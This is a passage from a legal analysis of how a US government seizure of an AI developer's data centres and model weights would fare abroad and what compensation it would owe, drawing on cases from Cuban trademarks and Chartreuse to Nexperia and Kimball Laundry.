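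A trial judge reluctantly concluded that a Cuban brewery had no trademark left to assign, after an expert testified that under Cuban law a company that lost all its capital ceased to exist. Judge John Minor Wisdom disagreed in the Fifth Circuit's *Maltina Corporation and Julio Blanco-herrera v. Cawy Bottling Company, Inc* (1972). He held that a trademark registered in the United States is located there, even if its owner is foreign. He reasoned that if Cuba could extinguish the trademark by dissolving the brewery, it would control valuable American property, "at least in a negative way". The former owners therefore kept the trademark, and Wisdom thought it mattered little which legal theory supported that result.

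His test was practical. He relied on an earlier case in which a Tampa company owed $100,000 for tobacco to a Cuban firm that the Cuban government had taken over. Cuba could take the firm's premises, but it could not make a debtor in Tampa pay, so it had never completed a seizure of the debt. On that approach, the US government can complete the seizure of a data centre in Virginia without anyone's help, but it needs Germany's cooperation to complete the seizure of one in Frankfurt.

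Friendly and Wisdom both objected to confiscation, and Wisdom stressed that Cuba had paid nothing. The US government would have to pay for what it took from an AI developer, so a foreign court that shared their reasoning might view the seizure more favorably. Payment would matter less to English judges, because their rule depends on where the property is, not on whether the taking was fair.

### Cuban songs in London

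Between the 1930s and the 1950s Peer, an American-owned group of music publishers, signed contracts acquiring the copyrights in thousands of Cuban songs. Cuba's Law 860 of August 1960 gave publishers 60 days to submit such contracts for official approval or forfeit their rights. Decades later a Cuban state publisher claimed the British copyrights, arguing that Peer had never obtained approval. In *Peer International v. Termidor*, the Court of Appeal in London ruled for Peer in July 2003.

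Mok (2005), in *Foreign Act of State and Public Policy Exceptions*, sets out the Cuban side's best argument, which was that English public policy supported the Cuban law because it protected composers who had sold their songs for very little, under contracts that English courts might themselves have refused to enforce. Lord Justice Aldous did not accept that this was the law's only purpose, since it also took Peer's copyrights without payment. He also refused on principle to make exceptions for foreign laws that English judges approved of, because judges would then have to assess the merits of other countries' legislation, with unpredictable results.

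That refusal matters for a US seizure because the United States would be asking as an ally. In 1942 an English judge had enforced a decree by which the Norwegian government requisitioned its country's ships, reasoning that Britain and Norway were fighting together for their existence. But in 1951 Patrick Devlin, then a trial judge, declined to follow him in a case about gold that a Dutch bank had deposited in London before the war. The Dutch government in exile, with British approval, had issued a decree transferring the gold to the Dutch state. Devlin held that the decree could not affect gold that was in England. Aldous agreed with Devlin and said the 1942 judge had been wrong.

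An agency claiming a copy of weights in London would be relying on a wartime judgment that the Court of Appeal rejected in *Peer*. A real wartime emergency might still persuade a court, as Mok suggests, since *Peer* was a peacetime dispute about music.

However, keeping a copyright out of a foreign government's hands does not settle who owns it. A judge later found for the Cuban publisher in a trial over the British copyright in 14 songs, according to *Peer International Corporation v Editoria Musical De Cuba* (2007), a note by the London barristers' chambers 8 New Square.

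### Where an intangible is

A physical drive is wherever it happens to be. Lawyers need a rule for things with no body, and the rule depends on the type of asset:

| Asset | Where courts usually place it | What a US seizure would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, copyrights, registered trademarks | The country whose law created the right | The developer's rights under every other country's law |
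| Shares | Usually the country where the company is incorporated | Shares in foreign companies, unless the government controls whoever owns them |
| Money owed by a customer | Where a court can make the customer pay | Debts of customers who are out of reach of US courts |
| Trade secrets | No settled answer | Probably the use that foreign companies lawfully make of them |

Someone who writes a program gets a separate copyright in each country that protects it. If the US government somehow acquired Anthropic's American copyright in its source code, Anthropic would still own its British copyright and could sue in London over copying in Britain. Section 1498 likewise excludes claims that arise abroad.

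A developer might have a copyright in Britain that it lacks in the United States. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects some computer-generated works that have no human author, and gives the copyright to the person who made the arrangements for creating them. No court has decided whether this protection covers model weights, and the British government has consulted on repealing the provision.

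Trade secrets are harder to assign to a country, because no government grants them. A court could choose the owner's home country, the place where the files are, or the place where somebody misuses the information. If it chose the owner's home country, a seizure of a Californian company's secrets might take effect in every country, which seems hard to reconcile with *Peer* and *Maltina*. English lawyers also still argue about whether confidential information is property at all, and English judges mostly protect it by enforcing a duty of confidence between particular people.

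Wisdom's practical test gives the most sensible result here. An agency in San Francisco that learned a developer's training methods could not stop a British company from using them with the owner's permission. A British judge would probably not take the secret away from anyone in Britain just because the agency knew it.

### Spain takes a sherry company's parent

The territorial limit does much less to protect a foreign subsidiary if the government takes the parent's shares at home. That was the main issue in *Williams and Humbert*. The Mateos family owned Rumasa, a Spanish group that included banks and an English company, Williams & Humbert, which sold Dry Sack sherry. In June 1983 Spain passed a law taking all the shares in Rumasa and its Spanish subsidiaries. The official reason was that rash speculation and lending threatened the economy. The law provided for a fair price.

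The government's managers then had Williams & Humbert sue in England, alleging that the family had improperly moved the Dry Sack trademark to a company in Jersey. Rumasa and two Spanish banks also sued over $46 million that had allegedly gone missing from one of the banks. The family denied this and argued that in any case an English court should not help Spain enforce a confiscation.

All five judges in the House of Lords ruled against the family. Spain had already taken the shares, which were in Spanish companies and located in Spain. Rumasa still owned Williams & Humbert, which still owned any claim to the trademark, and an English court could hear that claim in the ordinary way. Templeman returned to his railway example. If Britain took the shares of an English company that owned the line from Dieppe to Paris, Britain would own the company and the company would still own the line, though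 France could take the line.

This is hard to reconcile with *Maltina*. Cuba could not affect an American trademark by abolishing the Cuban company that owned it, yet Spain could take over an English company's Spanish parent and have the English company pursue its trademark claim. The results differ partly because Spain promised to pay and kept the companies in existence. But American judges also seem more willing to examine how a company changed hands. In a 1956 case about a Hungarian family firm, which Judge Wisdom quoted in *Maltina*, the Second Circuit refused to let Hungary take American assets "indirectly through confiscation of firm ownership". The English courts accept the change of owner and ask only what rights the company has. The US government might therefore gain control of a British subsidiary by seizing its American parent more easily than a foreign government could gain control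 of an American subsidiary, particularly if the foreign government had paid nothing.

None of this helps an agency that has taken possession of a building under section 18, because the seizure does not transfer the parent's shares or its rights as a shareholder in other companies.

### Orders to bring things home

An American court can also affect things abroad by giving orders to someone it can punish at home. In 2013 federal agents investigating drug trafficking obtained a warrant for a customer's emails, which Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won on appeal in 2016, because the law on stored communications did not apply outside the United States. In March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control" even if it is in another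 country. The Court then dismissed the case as moot.

Under the CLOUD Act, a warrant served on Amazon in the United States could cover files, including model weights, that its customer Anthropic stores with it in Frankfurt. But the act only removes the objection that the data is abroad. Agents would still need a warrant, which is for collecting evidence of a crime, not for equipping the armed forces. The act also covers only what providers hold for their customers, so it does not require a developer to hand over its own weights from its own servers.

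Other court orders can reach a company's own documents abroad. In the early 1980s a grand jury investigating the commodities trader Marc Rich demanded papers from his company in Switzerland, and a judge fined the company $50,000 for every day it failed to produce them. The company eventually began to comply, but in August 1983 Swiss officials seized some of the papers to keep them in the country.

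A section 18 order works in a similar way, because it is addressed to a company in the United States. If the government placed a valid order for a drive carrying Claude, Anthropic could not avoid the order by moving every copy to Dublin. It would have to bring one back or commit a felony. In practice the government would rarely need a foreign copy, because there would be an identical one in Virginia or Oregon. But it could not easily stop people abroad from using their copies.

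### A British subsidiary with 500 researchers

Suppose a developer based in San Francisco wholly owns a British company that employs 500 researchers in London. The British company keeps a copy of the parent's weights on servers in England and uses the weights under a licence from the parent. The developer refuses a valid section 18 order, and the President takes possession of its American offices and data centre.

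The votes in the British company belong to the parent, which still has its own directors, and not to the agency in charge. Those directors could leave the British directors alone, or encourage them to keep serving European customers from the English servers for as long as the licence allowed. If the agency asked an English court for the servers on the ground that it had seized the developer, it would almost certainly lose. Its claim would be weaker than the Dutch government's, which at least rested on a decree covering the gold.

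The agency could still disrupt work in London. The British researchers probably depend on code, accounts and chips that people in San Francisco control, and the agency could tell the staff there to cut off their access. But doing so would lose the agency whatever the 500 researchers were contributing.

Suppose instead that Congress authorised the government to take the parent's shares, and the government appointed a new board. That board would control the parent's votes in the British company. Under the Companies Act 2006, a majority of votes at a meeting can remove a director, normally after 28 days' notice, and a company's articles often let a parent do so immediately in writing. The British company's new directors could then order staff to send the weights to California, delete the English copy or stop serving customers. They would owe duties to the British company as well as to its shareholder,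 and would have to use their own judgment, but the interests of a healthy company with one shareholder seldom differ much from the shareholder's.

A dispute over Koza Altin, a Turkish gold-mining company, shows how an English court would probably treat the new board. In October 2015 a Turkish judge appointed trustees to run the company during a criminal investigation involving the Ipek family, which controlled it. The Turkish state later took over the power to choose its directors. Koza Altin owned all the ordinary shares in an English company, Koza Ltd, into which it had put £60 million. Koza Ltd's sole director, Hamdi Akin Ipek, says the Turkish government was persecuting him as an opponent. When Koza Altin tried to remove him, he asked the English courts not to recognise the people acting in its name.

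He lost that argument in the Court of Appeal's *Koza Ltd & Anor. v Koza Altin Işletmeleri AS* (2022). Sir Julian Flaux wrote that the directors by then owed their positions to Turkish legislation and executive decisions, which an English court will not question except in extreme cases. His examples were the Nazi law that stripped Jews of their citizenship and Iraq's seizure of Kuwaiti aircraft after it invaded Kuwait. English judges had already declined to treat expropriation without compensation as an extreme case, and a congressional act that paid the shareholders would fall far short of that.

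Flaux also said that a foreign court's judgment gets closer scrutiny than a foreign law. If the directors had owed their positions only to a corrupt judge, an English court could have refused to recognise them. This would make little difference to a US seizure unless there were serious evidence that an American judge was corrupt.

If the President acted without Congress, as Truman did, an English court might not help the old directors much. In a 2021 case about Venezuela's gold in London, the UK Supreme Court held that English judges do not decide whether a foreign government's executive act in its own country was lawful under that country's law, so the old directors would first need to win in an American court. They could then ask an English court to recognise the judgment.

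### One share and ten years

Koza Altin's victory still did not remove Ipek from the board. On 11 September 2015, ten days after police searched the group's headquarters and about six weeks before the trustees took over, Koza Ltd had issued two new "A" shares. They carried no dividends or votes, but the company could not appoint or remove a director without their holders' consent. Ipek holds the remaining one. According to the High Court's *Koza Altin İşletmeleri AŞ v Koza Ltd & Anor* (2025), he had kept the parent company off the board for nearly a decade, during which the two sides had made 25 applications and had 17 hearings in the High Court alone.

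A sole director can spend or move much of a company's assets in that time. Koza Altin complained that Ipek had spent most of Koza Ltd's cash. Koza Ltd also transferred 99 per cent of its interest in its main mining project, in Alaska, to a Delaware subsidiary for $100. A judge then restricted what Koza Ltd could do with its assets.

Koza Altin disputes that Koza Ltd validly issued the share, and no court has decided the point. Koza Altin asked the High Court to wind up Koza Ltd, but in September 2025 Mr Justice Thompsell refused to do so without a trial. Ipek had promised to stop disputing the authority of Koza Altin's directors, and Koza Ltd's articles let its shareholders tell the directors to do particular things if 75 per cent of the votes support it. The judge therefore thought the parent might now get its way without replacing Ipek.

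An AI developer that expected a seizure could quickly copy Ipek's arrangement. Its British company could issue one share to a charity or university, with a veto over changes to the board and, if drafted more carefully than Ipek's, over any instruction about the weights. The parent's directors would have to agree while they still controlled the parent, and they would be giving an outsider a permanent veto over part of their business. Their shareholders might also sue them. But the arrangement would cost little compared with the legal fees in *Koza*.

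### What the British government could do

British ministers could also intervene under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets them review a change of control over a British company, including one that results from a change in its foreign parent, and impose conditions. Buyers need approval before acquiring more than a quarter of the votes in a company in certain fields, including AI. Ministers used the act in 2022 to make the chipmaker Nexperia sell most of a factory in Wales. They could order the British company to keep its copy of the weights in England, or to refuse the new board's instructions about who could use them. It is less clear that the act covers a section 18 seizure, since the agency would acquire a building in America and no shares.

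The British Parliament passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 because it objected to American antitrust cases. The act lets a minister forbid people in Britain to give a foreign court or authority commercial documents held outside the foreign country, if the demand infringes British sovereignty. It defines a document to include any device used to store material, which seems to include a drive holding model weights.

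Parliament could also pass its own seizure law. In April 2025 the Chinese owner of British Steel seemed likely to let the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe go out. Parliament met on a Saturday and passed an act that day that lets ministers direct steel companies and take control of the assets of those that do not comply. The owner kept its shares, much as American mill owners did in 1952.

Britain would have strong reasons not to use any of these powers against the United States, which shares intelligence with it and sells it a good deal of its computing. It would more likely ask for assurances, perhaps that British customers would keep their access. If it did seize the subsidiary, it would control the building and the copy of the weights held there. But it could not make the 500 researchers stay any more than Washington could, because British law also does not let a court order an employee to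 work.

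## Two seizures that lost part of the company: Chartreuse and Nexperia

France took control of the Chartreuse liqueur business in 1903, but the monks who had its secret recipe left for Spain. The Netherlands took control of the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025 but lost control of a factory in China that had to finish its chips.

### The monks leave for Spain

The Carthusians, a Catholic order of monks, made the liqueur Chartreuse near their monastery in the French Alps and sold it around the world. According to the history published by the monks' brand, the liqueur contains 130 plants, and its recipe goes back to a seven-page manuscript of 1764 that divided production into seven operations.

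A French law of 1 July 1901 required religious orders to obtain permission to exist, and the Carthusians did not get it. On 31 March 1903 a court in Grenoble dissolved their congregation and appointed a liquidator, Henri Lecouturier, to sell its property. Soldiers evicted the monks about a month later.

The monks had set up a Spanish company in December 1901 under three laymen they trusted, and they already owned an old spinning and weaving mill in Tarragona. They began making the liqueur there in 1904, with some herbs imported from France.

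Their other precaution failed. The order could not legally own property in France, so it kept the business in the name of an individual, most recently an abbé called Rey. Lecouturier sued, and the French courts decided that Rey was only holding the business for the order, so the business went to the liquidator.

### What the buyer got

On paper, Lecouturier got almost everything. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Baglin v. Cusenier Co* (1908), the Grenoble judgment gave him assets that included the goodwill, trademarks, bottle designs, machinery and stock. In France the monks could no longer use their own labels.

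He did not get the recipe. He hired a skilled distiller and chemical assistants, who experimented at the old distillery in Fourvoirie until he was satisfied with the result. He then sold their liqueur in the monks' bottles, and his American agent told customers that the packaging had not changed.

In June 1906 Lecouturier sold the business to a new company, the Compagnie Fermière de la Grande Chartreuse, for 629,100 francs. That was about 9 per cent of the business's value in 1897, which the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *Compagnie fermière de la Grande Chartreuse et Pascalis contre Rey* (1913) gives as 7 million francs. The forced sale and the liabilities the buyer had to take on probably explain some of the gap. But any bidder also knew that the monks were making the original liqueur in Spain and suing in several countries.

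### The courts outside France

In *Baglin v. Cusenier Co* (1905), a judge in the U.S. Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York accepted that France could seize whatever it found in France, including trademarks. But he could not see how that allowed anyone to sell a different cordial in the United States under the monks' labels.

The monks said the French product was a fake but would not disclose their formula, so on appeal Judge Alfred Coxe could not say with certainty that the two liqueurs differed. The monks' experts called the French product exceedingly bad but declined to taste it in front of the official taking evidence. The appeal court let the importer keep using the name "Chartreuse" as long as it made clear that the monks had not made the liqueur.

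In March 1910 the House of Lords ruled for the monks in *Lecouturier and Others v Rey and Others*. The English trademark was outside France, so the confiscation did not affect it. In *Baglin v. Cusenier Co*, decided in May 1911, the U.S. Supreme Court removed the exception that Coxe's court had allowed. The French company could sell its liqueur in the United States and say truthfully where and how it was made, but could not call it Chartreuse.

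The two American courts had disagreed about what the liquidator acquired. Judge Walter Noyes, who dissented from Coxe's reasoning, thought Lecouturier had taken over more than "the bricks and mortar of the distillery", because the monks had not moved their business out of France before the court appointed him. Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for the Supreme Court, reasoned that the business consisted of making a liqueur by a secret process, and found that Lecouturier had neither seized that secret nor acquired it in any other way. Because the monks still had the process, they still had the business and the American trademarks that went with it. The Swiss court reasoned similarly in 1913 that expropriating a factory does not transfer an enterprise whose essence is a secret the owner still uses elsewhere. A Geneva court had already ordered the buyer and others to pay 80,000 francs in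 damages, about an eighth of the price of the whole business.

The buyer went bankrupt in 1929. Difford's Guide's *Distillerie Chartreuse Aiguenoire* attributes the failure to poor sales and says the copy never came close to the original. According to Pleasure Wine's *History of the Chartreuse*, a wine merchant's account, local traders bought the failed company's shares and offered them to the monks, who got back the distillery and the French brand. In 1935 a landslide destroyed the distillery, and the monks moved production to nearby Voiron.

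These accounts come from people who sell or admire the monks' liqueur, and Coxe's court had heard no convincing evidence that drinkers could tell the difference. The French company had also lost the name in some of its best export markets, and from 1905 a French court let the monks sell their Spanish liqueur in France as the work of the Carthusian fathers. It is therefore hard to say how much the missing recipe contributed to the company's failure. Still, the company failed even though it owned the original distillery and the original French name.

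### A veto over Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, many of which cost a few cents each. Carmakers use them in almost every electrical part of a car. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned Nexperia since 2019, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was Nexperia's chief executive.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that the government had never used. He said he feared that Nexperia's technology and production capacity would leave Europe. Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order* reports that the order barred Nexperia and 30 related entities worldwide from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. The minister could block or reverse the company's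 decisions.

The government had a veto but took no shares and ran no factories, though much of the press called this a seizure. Section 18 would give a President much more power.

The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which deals with disputes inside companies, went further. At the request of Nexperia's European managers, it suspended Zhang on 1 October. On 7 October, after a hearing, it upheld the suspension and appointed an outside director with a casting vote. It also placed nearly all the votes on Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator, as Nexperia explained to its customers. Wingtech kept ownership of the shares and the right to any profits. Legally, the Dutch side now controlled the head office and, through it, the subsidiaries, including those in China.

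### Two halves of one company

Nexperia's European factories made wafers, which are silicon discs with the circuits already on them. Other plants cut up the wafers and packaged the chips, and about 70 per cent of the packaging took place in Dongguan, in southern China.

On 4 October China's commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary from exporting finished chips. Later that month the subsidiary told its staff they could ignore instructions from outside China. The head office then stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the subsidiary had not paid for them. According to Nexperia, the Chinese managers also misappropriated company seals, which Chinese firms use much as others use signatures, and opened unauthorised bank accounts. Wingtech blames the split on the Dutch intervention.

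Car makers felt the shortage within weeks because they generally have to test and approve even a cheap replacement part before fitting it. Honda stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, at the end of October, and the German parts maker Bosch cut working hours at a factory in Salzgitter. In November Honda told investors that the shortage would reduce its annual operating profit by about 150 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion. *Nexperia China claims to be making chips using 12-inch wafers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Honda also suspended production at factories in Japan and China.

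The two governments backed down before the two halves of Nexperia did. China began exempting some exports in November, and Karremans suspended his order on the 19th, after seven weeks. S&P Global reported in *Dutch government relinquishes control of Nexperia amid supply chain concerns* that longer-term worries remained. Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia, because the court's measures did not depend on the minister's order.

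On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run and left those measures in force. The court mentioned broken agreements with the economy ministry and curbs on European managers' authority, according to Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*. Wingtech pointed out that the investigation also covers the interim managers who replaced Zhang, in a statement carried by the state-run Global Times.

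Each half has since been trying to replace the other. Nexperia is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. The Chinese subsidiary says it has found its own source of wafers, which are larger than those it used to get from Europe. Tom's Hardware thinks the most likely supplier is a Shanghai factory that Zhang controls. By August the subsidiary claimed to have reached mass production less than eleven months after losing its European wafers, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. No independent source seems to have confirmed how much it makes.

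The split has been expensive for both sides. IO+'s *Nexperia parent company risks (reputational) damage* (2026) described job cuts at Nexperia and a collapse in revenue at Wingtech, whose auditor would not approve its accounts. In October, Nexperia complained that it could not get financial information from its own Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

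Li (2026) reported in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* that in early November Nexperia claimed $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others for allegedly building a rival supply chain. Wingtech has its own lawsuits in Dongguan, where a court froze Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan in August.

Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) describes a later dispute over control of Nexperia. On 4 November Wingtech told the Shanghai stock exchange that the officials appointed by the Dutch court wanted a "Two Circles" structure, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take control of the rest. Wingtech called this expropriation. The officials denied that they were preparing to sell a majority stake or split the company, but said that Wingtech in effect already controls the Chinese subsidiaries.

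On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan within seven days. In one, Wingtech demanded all the shares in Nexperia for nothing if the Dutch investigation went ahead. According to Wingtech, the fines for disobedience could reach €300 million. Wingtech said on 16 November that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China. Wingtech may be right about China, but the Dutch courts could presumably collect the fines from its stake in Nexperia.

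Stefan Tilger, Nexperia's interim chief executive, told Reuters on 10 November that the two halves could still reunite (TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026)). That looks unlikely after more than a year of lawsuits, and each new factory gives both sides less reason to reunite.

### What stayed and what escaped

| Asset | Chartreuse | Nexperia |
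|---|---|---|
| Plant at home | Stayed: the distillery at Fourvoirie | Stayed: the European wafer factories |
| Plant abroad | Escaped: the mill in Tarragona | Escaped: the packaging factory in Dongguan |
| Secret or know-how | Escaped with the monks | Mostly stayed, though the Chinese subsidiary can make some of the same chips |
| People | Escaped | Split: the European managers stayed and the Chinese ones broke away |
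| Rights at home | Stayed: the French trademarks | Stayed: votes on the parent's shares, under an administrator |
| Rights abroad | Escaped: the British, American and Swiss trademarks | In dispute: control of the Chinese subsidiaries, and a Chinese court has frozen some assets |

The Chartreuse seizure quickly and completely lost the assets that are hardest to secure. Nexperia kept its patents, its head office and most of its expertise, but lost control of its factory in Dongguan. The Dutch side's legal rights over the plant were strong elsewhere but not in Dongguan itself.

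### A recipe, a wafer and a file

A frontier AI developer resembles the monks in some ways, because its researchers are free to leave with what they know. Model weights differ from the recipe, which Lecouturier's distiller had to guess at and could never be sure he had got right. An agency that found a usable copy of the weights would have exactly the same model as the developer, and another copy in Dublin would not affect the agency's own work.

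The monks' recipe was on paper too, but they could take it away and leave nothing useful behind. A developer could do the same only by deleting every copy in the United States, or destroying the keys, before the agency arrived. That would cut off its American customers and, if the developer already had a valid section 18 order, might well amount to a wilful refusal to fill the order.

Hughes's reasoning would also change. He left the American business with the monks partly because the liquidator never had their secret, but a government with the weights could argue that the essence of the business had passed to it. A British court would probably still let Anthropic keep the British trademark in "Claude", under the general rule about property abroad. Losing the name mattered to the Compagnie Fermière because it had to sell its bottles to the public, but an army could run a model on its own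 servers without the trademark.

In other ways the agency would be worse off than Lecouturier. The monks could go on selling the same liqueur for decades, and a buyer who had obtained the formula in 1903 could have done the same. Seized weights would start to fall behind rival models within months, and the people who could improve them might have left. But those people couldn't start again in an old spinning mill, as the monks did. They would need a company with a great many chips, so most would end up at a rival developer, perhaps nearby.

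Nexperia's troubles came from splitting a production line. Europe had wafers but not enough packaging, China had packaging but no wafers, and neither could fill an order alone. A data centre in Frankfurt with a copy of Claude can answer customers' questions without San Francisco, unless it depends on keys or accounts that people there control. If a seizure cut a developer in two, both halves might be able to serve their customers the next morning. The foreign half would find it much harder to train a new model. Here the comparison with Nexperia is closer, because training takes far more chips, and most of the best chips come from factories in Taiwan. But a data centre doesn't need new chips every week, and an American seizure would give Taiwan no obvious reason to stop selling them.

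Karremans's order would also work badly on model weights. It barred Nexperia from moving its assets for a year, which is a sensible way to stop a company from shipping machinery to China, because that takes months and leaves an empty building. But someone can send a copy of a terabyte of weights abroad in minutes while the original stays in place, so an inspector might notice nothing.

The comparison is closer for subsidiaries. A Dutch court gave Nexperia's head office all the authority it could, but the head office still could not get its Chinese subsidiaries' accounts, because local managers, a local court and the Chinese government opposed it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, and their main foreign subsidiaries are in friendly countries whose courts would probably recognise a board lawfully installed by Congress. But a British or Irish government that objected to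 the seizure could still side with the local managers, as Beijing did, and it wouldn't need to ban any exports.

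## What the government would have to pay

Under section 18, a company that fills an order gets compensation for the articles. If the President takes a company's facility, the U.S. Code provides for compensation "as rental". Under the wartime seizure power, 10 U.S.C. § 4882, owners are similarly entitled to "a fair and just rental". Neither provision specifies how to calculate the rent or when the government must pay it.

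The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. If the rent did not cover everything the government had taken, the developer could sue the United States for the difference in the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act.

### Rent for a building full of chips

Rent is a good measure of what the government owes for seizing a steel mill, because most of what the mill earns comes from its land, furnaces and machinery. Rent for an AI developer's data centre leaves out much more of what the developer earns. Suppose a developer owns a data centre with 20,000 chips, and cloud providers charge $3 an hour for a chip of that kind. Rent for six months, or about 4,380 hours, would be roughly $263 million. The figure would be the same if the chips were used for weather forecasting, so it doesn't include the value of the developer's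 models.

Office rent would be an even worse measure. An Anthropic employee's desk might rent for $15,000 a year, a tiny fraction of the company's revenue per employee.

The government would say that it owes rent only for the building and machines it took. But if it also wanted the weights, it would probably have argued that they were part of the facility. Rent for the facility should then include rent for the weights.

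### An Omaha laundry

In November 1942 the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, which three brothers owned and ran, and used it to wash soldiers' laundry. It kept most of the 180 employees and left one of the brothers in charge of operations. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its own customers until the Army left in March 1946.

A jury awarded the company $70,000 a year in rent, $252,000 in total, and $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear and tear. It awarded nothing for the customers the company had lost, because the trial judge had refused to hear evidence about that loss.

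In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for five of the Supreme Court's nine justices, approved the rent but told the trial court to also consider what the company called its "trade routes", meaning its customer lists and the likelihood that those customers would keep using it. Frankfurter reasoned that when the government buys a business's building outright, the owner can usually move and keep the customers, so the government has not taken them. Kimball could not move because it would get its plant back, though nobody knew when, and running two laundries would not have been profitable. It could only wait while its customers went elsewhere.

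Justice William Douglas objected in dissent that the customers were useless to the Army, which never served them. Frankfurter answered that compensation depends on the owner's loss, whether or not the taker gains anything.

A developer's customers are comparable to the trade routes in *Kimball Laundry*, so that case would be a strong precedent for payment if a seizure shut down the developer's whole service. But a developer that kept serving customers from other data centres would be more like an owner who had moved, and the government could reasonably offer it only rent. Spare copies of the weights, which make a developer hard to seize, would therefore also reduce what the government had to pay.

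The company would also have to prove what its customers were worth. Frankfurter suggested considering whether it had earned more than a normal return on its physical property, or how much it had spent on winning customers. Even a business that was losing money might have valuable customers, which would help a developer that spends all its revenue on training. But he required "solid evidence". A company that cannot prove that a buyer would pay for its customers gets nothing for them, whereas a landowner always gets something for the land. He also observed that people are more likely to keep wanting their laundry done than to keep using the same laundry. AI customers who pay by use and can switch in an afternoon might be even less loyal.

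Kimball had asked for the fall in the property's market value between the day the Army arrived and the day it left. An AI developer would like that measure, because a model loses value quickly. The Court rejected it in favour of the rent that the two sides would probably have negotiated. The two measures may differ less than they seem to, because an owner renting out something that loses value quickly would charge for that loss. The jury's rent for the laundry already included normal depreciation.

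### Losses at a coal mine

Pewee Coal ran one of the mines that Roosevelt seized on 1 May 1943. The mine had lost $36,128.96 by the time the government returned it on 12 October. Pewee sued for the losses rather than for rent, and the Court of Claims awarded it $2,241.26, mostly for a pay rise that the War Labor Board had recommended. Only the government appealed the award.

All nine justices in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Pewee Coal Co* (1951) agreed that the government had taken the mine. Officials had required the company to fly the American flag and put up placards reading "United States Property!", and Justice Hugo Black declined to treat this as a pretence. Five justices upheld the award, but they disagreed about why:

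- Black and three others thought that a government that operates a business is entitled to its profits and must bear its losses, even if the owner would have lost more.
- Justice Stanley Reed, whose vote decided the case, thought the government owed only the extra losses that it had caused. He pointed out, in the Supreme Court decision's only concurring opinion, that some railways and coal mines had been losing money for years.

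Suppose a developer is losing $1 billion a month, and the loss rises to $1.5 billion a month while an agency runs the business for six months. The government would owe $9 billion under Black's rule and $3 billion under Reed's. Reed's is the safer guide, because lower courts generally follow the narrowest reasoning that supports a divided decision. Black also did not need to decide whether the government owed the rest of Pewee's losses, because Pewee had not appealed for them.

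The government might argue that under section 18 it was operating a building, not the developer's business. That argument would be hard to sustain if its officials were charging computing to the developer's cloud account. If they never used the account, the developer's cloud bills would be more like the loss in *Omnia*, where the government frustrated a contract without taking it.

Accidents would raise the same disagreement. According to the Court of Claims' *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States*, the government held the mine three times, each time with the company's president as operating manager, and a fire closed it for about five months of the third period. A similar accident in a data centre might be a training run that failed after weeks of work. On Black's view, the agency in charge would bear the cost, while on Reed's, the developer would have to show that the run would have succeeded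 without the agency.

### What Monsanto had been promised

Monsanto's case, unlike those two, involved secrets. The company had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides registered. The agency wanted to use the data when considering rivals' applications and to disclose some of it to the public.

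In the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), Justice Harry Blackmun held that trade secrets were property under Missouri law and that the Fifth Amendment protected them. Whether the agency had taken them depended on what Congress had promised when Monsanto handed them over:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Would using or disclosing it be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
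| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing definite | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The agency would not disclose trade secrets, or use them for rivals without consent | Yes, if the statute's arbitration scheme did not make up the loss |
| After 30 September 1978 | Limited protection, with much of the data open to disclosure | No |

Monsanto argued that a criminal law against leaks by federal employees also amounted to a promise of confidentiality. The Court disagreed because that law covers only unauthorised disclosures. A developer that lends its weights to a government laboratory for testing should therefore get a written promise about who may use them and for what.

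A developer whose weights are seized has not given them up in return for a licence. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it required them to give up, and that permission to sell the rest was not a benefit that excused it from paying. A developer would compare its weights to the raisins. The government would point out that, unlike the growers, a developer still has its weights after an agency copies them.

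In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, Justice Blackmun wrote that a trade secret's value lies in the competitive advantage of exclusive access, so it was irrelevant that Monsanto could still use its data after disclosure. An agency that kept a model's weights secret and used them only for the Army would leave most of that advantage intact, and would probably owe something like a licence fee. If it gave the weights to a rival developer, it might owe nearly their full value. The developer could not block the transfer merely because a private company would benefit. The Court held that helping Monsanto's competitors served a public use, since Congress wanted to avoid duplicate research and get new products to consumers sooner.

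### Tobacco recipes in Massachusetts

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity. State officials could publish the lists if that might reduce risks to public health. The companies had tried and failed to copy one another's recipes by chemical analysis, and said a ranked list would make copying much easier.

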